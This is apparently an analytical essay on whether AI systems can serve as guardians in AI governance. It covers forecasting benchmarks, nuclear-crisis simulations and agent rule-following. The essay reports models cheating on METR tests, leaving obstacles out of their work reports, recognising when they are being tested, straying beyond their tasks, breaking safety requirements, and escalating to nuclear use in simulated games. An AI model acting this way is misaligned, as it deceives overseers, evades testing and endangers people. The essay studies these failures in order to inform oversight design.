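METR's November update also included work that depends on judgement. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model to write code by checking automatically whether the code works, but they can't quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice or whether it was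 wise to accuse a government of hiding weapons.

### Forecasting events

AI has improved faster at forecasting than some forecasters expected. Metaculus (2026), which runs a website where people estimate the probability of future events, said in February that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, but projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the site's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

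The projection concerned general models answering a standard prompt, but the leading AI forecasters are mostly specialised systems built on such models. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens tournament wins to exhibition results. ForecastBench, a changing set of questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a better test. In July the institute found that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters, meaning that their results were statistically indistinguishable.

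Speed accounts for much of this success. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take a person a week, and one system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Most tournament questions are also about events that the forecaster can't influence, which makes them grade 2 even when they concern politics.

A guardian choosing an action needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance that a rival will start again in secret if someone destroys its data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, and they are preparing a new test.

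Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a guardian, much as arrest records from tipped-off shipments could mislead the port. If governments mostly sabotage projects already close to success, sabotaged projects may succeed more often than others, even though the sabotage slowed every one of them. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real crisis.

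Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics during the year. Some experts reply that events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and that misses about AI are bound to cluster because its abilities tend to rise together. Either way, a guardian estimating how close a rival is to superintelligence would be relying on AI forecasters in a field where they have done badly.

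### Predicting an opponent in a crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in simulated crises. The models played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The actions ranged from complete surrender, which Payne scored at −95, to all-out nuclear war, which he scored at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

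The models predicted each other fairly well in games without a deadline. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. On Payne's scale, threatening to use nuclear weapons started at 125 points and using them at 450.

Deadlines led to much worse forecasting mistakes. In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, often doing less than it had announced. Gemini predicted that it would again stop short of nuclear weapons on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack, which the simulation's accident rule turned into all-out war. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one.

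A low average error can hide this kind of failure. A forecaster that misses by 50 points on each of 19 turns and by 900 on the twentieth has an average error of 92.5. It would look about as accurate as the models in Payne's games without deadlines, even though it missed the move that mattered most.

The models were also aggressive. Claude used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, though only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only once. Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. A government advised by models like these might respond to a small attack with a larger one, whereas supporters of mutual sabotage expect a small attack to give a rival the chance to back down.

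Twenty-one games are too few for precise rates. Payne also tied the deadlines to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. The models played other models rather than people, and newer ones have since replaced them. But the aggression may not be due only to Payne's game. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which AI models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

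### Staying within the rules

Current agents are also unreliable at duties that need little foresight, where a system only has to stay within its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated in METR's tests. A guardian that cheated similarly could appear to succeed without having done its job.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of GPT-6 Astra, can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted. thezvi adds that the model tends to stray from its task, which the post calls "mission creep". This is one commentator's opinion, not a measurement.

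In a safety report that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Both tendencies would make a guardian harder to supervise, because its operators rely on its reports and on pre-deployment tests.

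Agents also break rules in ordinary work. ShellBench, a new set of tests, gives them personal tasks involving emails, calendars and bills. In 15.7% of attempts, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke at least one safety requirement, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. Many of these failures look like carelessness rather than ambition, such as when an agent forgot that somebody had to collect a child from school. In about a tenth of the attempts that produced the right result, the agent still broke a safety requirement, so a supervisor who checked only results would have missed these violations.

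The agents were inconsistent too. GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer, succeeded on all three identical attempts at fewer than half of the tasks. Software that compares a DNA order with a fixed list gives the same answer every time it checks the same order. It can miss a dangerous sequence, but its mistakes are limited to the two answers it can give, "match" and "no match". A narrow classifier, a program trained to sort items into categories such as genuine and fraudulent payments, is also consistent and limited to a fixed set of answers. Neither program makes plans that could lead it to go beyond its task.

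The difference matters more when a system handles many cases. At 1,000 orders a day, an agent that stayed within its limits 99% of the time would exceed them about ten times a day, and a screener with a 1% error rate would make about ten mistakes. Each of the screener's mistakes would be a wrong answer about one order, but some of the agent's could be actions nobody had thought to forbid.

### Which system for which step?

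Fixed software is the better choice for steps at grades 0 and 1. Some steps also involve reading, such as judging a customer's explanation for ordering a dangerous sequence. For those, an AI model could supply only a probability and leave the decision to ordinary code, as in the guardrail designs. The model could still be wrong, but it couldn't change the limit or contact anyone if engineers gave it no way to.

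AI forecasters are already useful for many grade 2 steps, and officials can check them against hundreds of past questions. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that one forecasting company has worked for the British government. AI forecasters are less suitable for setting a limit on training computation, which depends on forecasting AI progress. Officials would do better to revise the limit often than to trust a forecast several years ahead.

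At grade 3, AI can help rule writers by suggesting how an opponent might get around a draft rule. A bad suggestion wastes a few hours of a reviewer's time, but an agent that acted on a bad prediction could cause real damage. Interdiction also involves grade 4 planning. No published test closely resembles the real task, and the results of the crisis games are a reason to leave such decisions to people.

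Officials waiting for better models shouldn't assume that better forecasters will also be better at following rules. Within about a year, AI went from trailing the best human forecasters to roughly matching them, but GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests.
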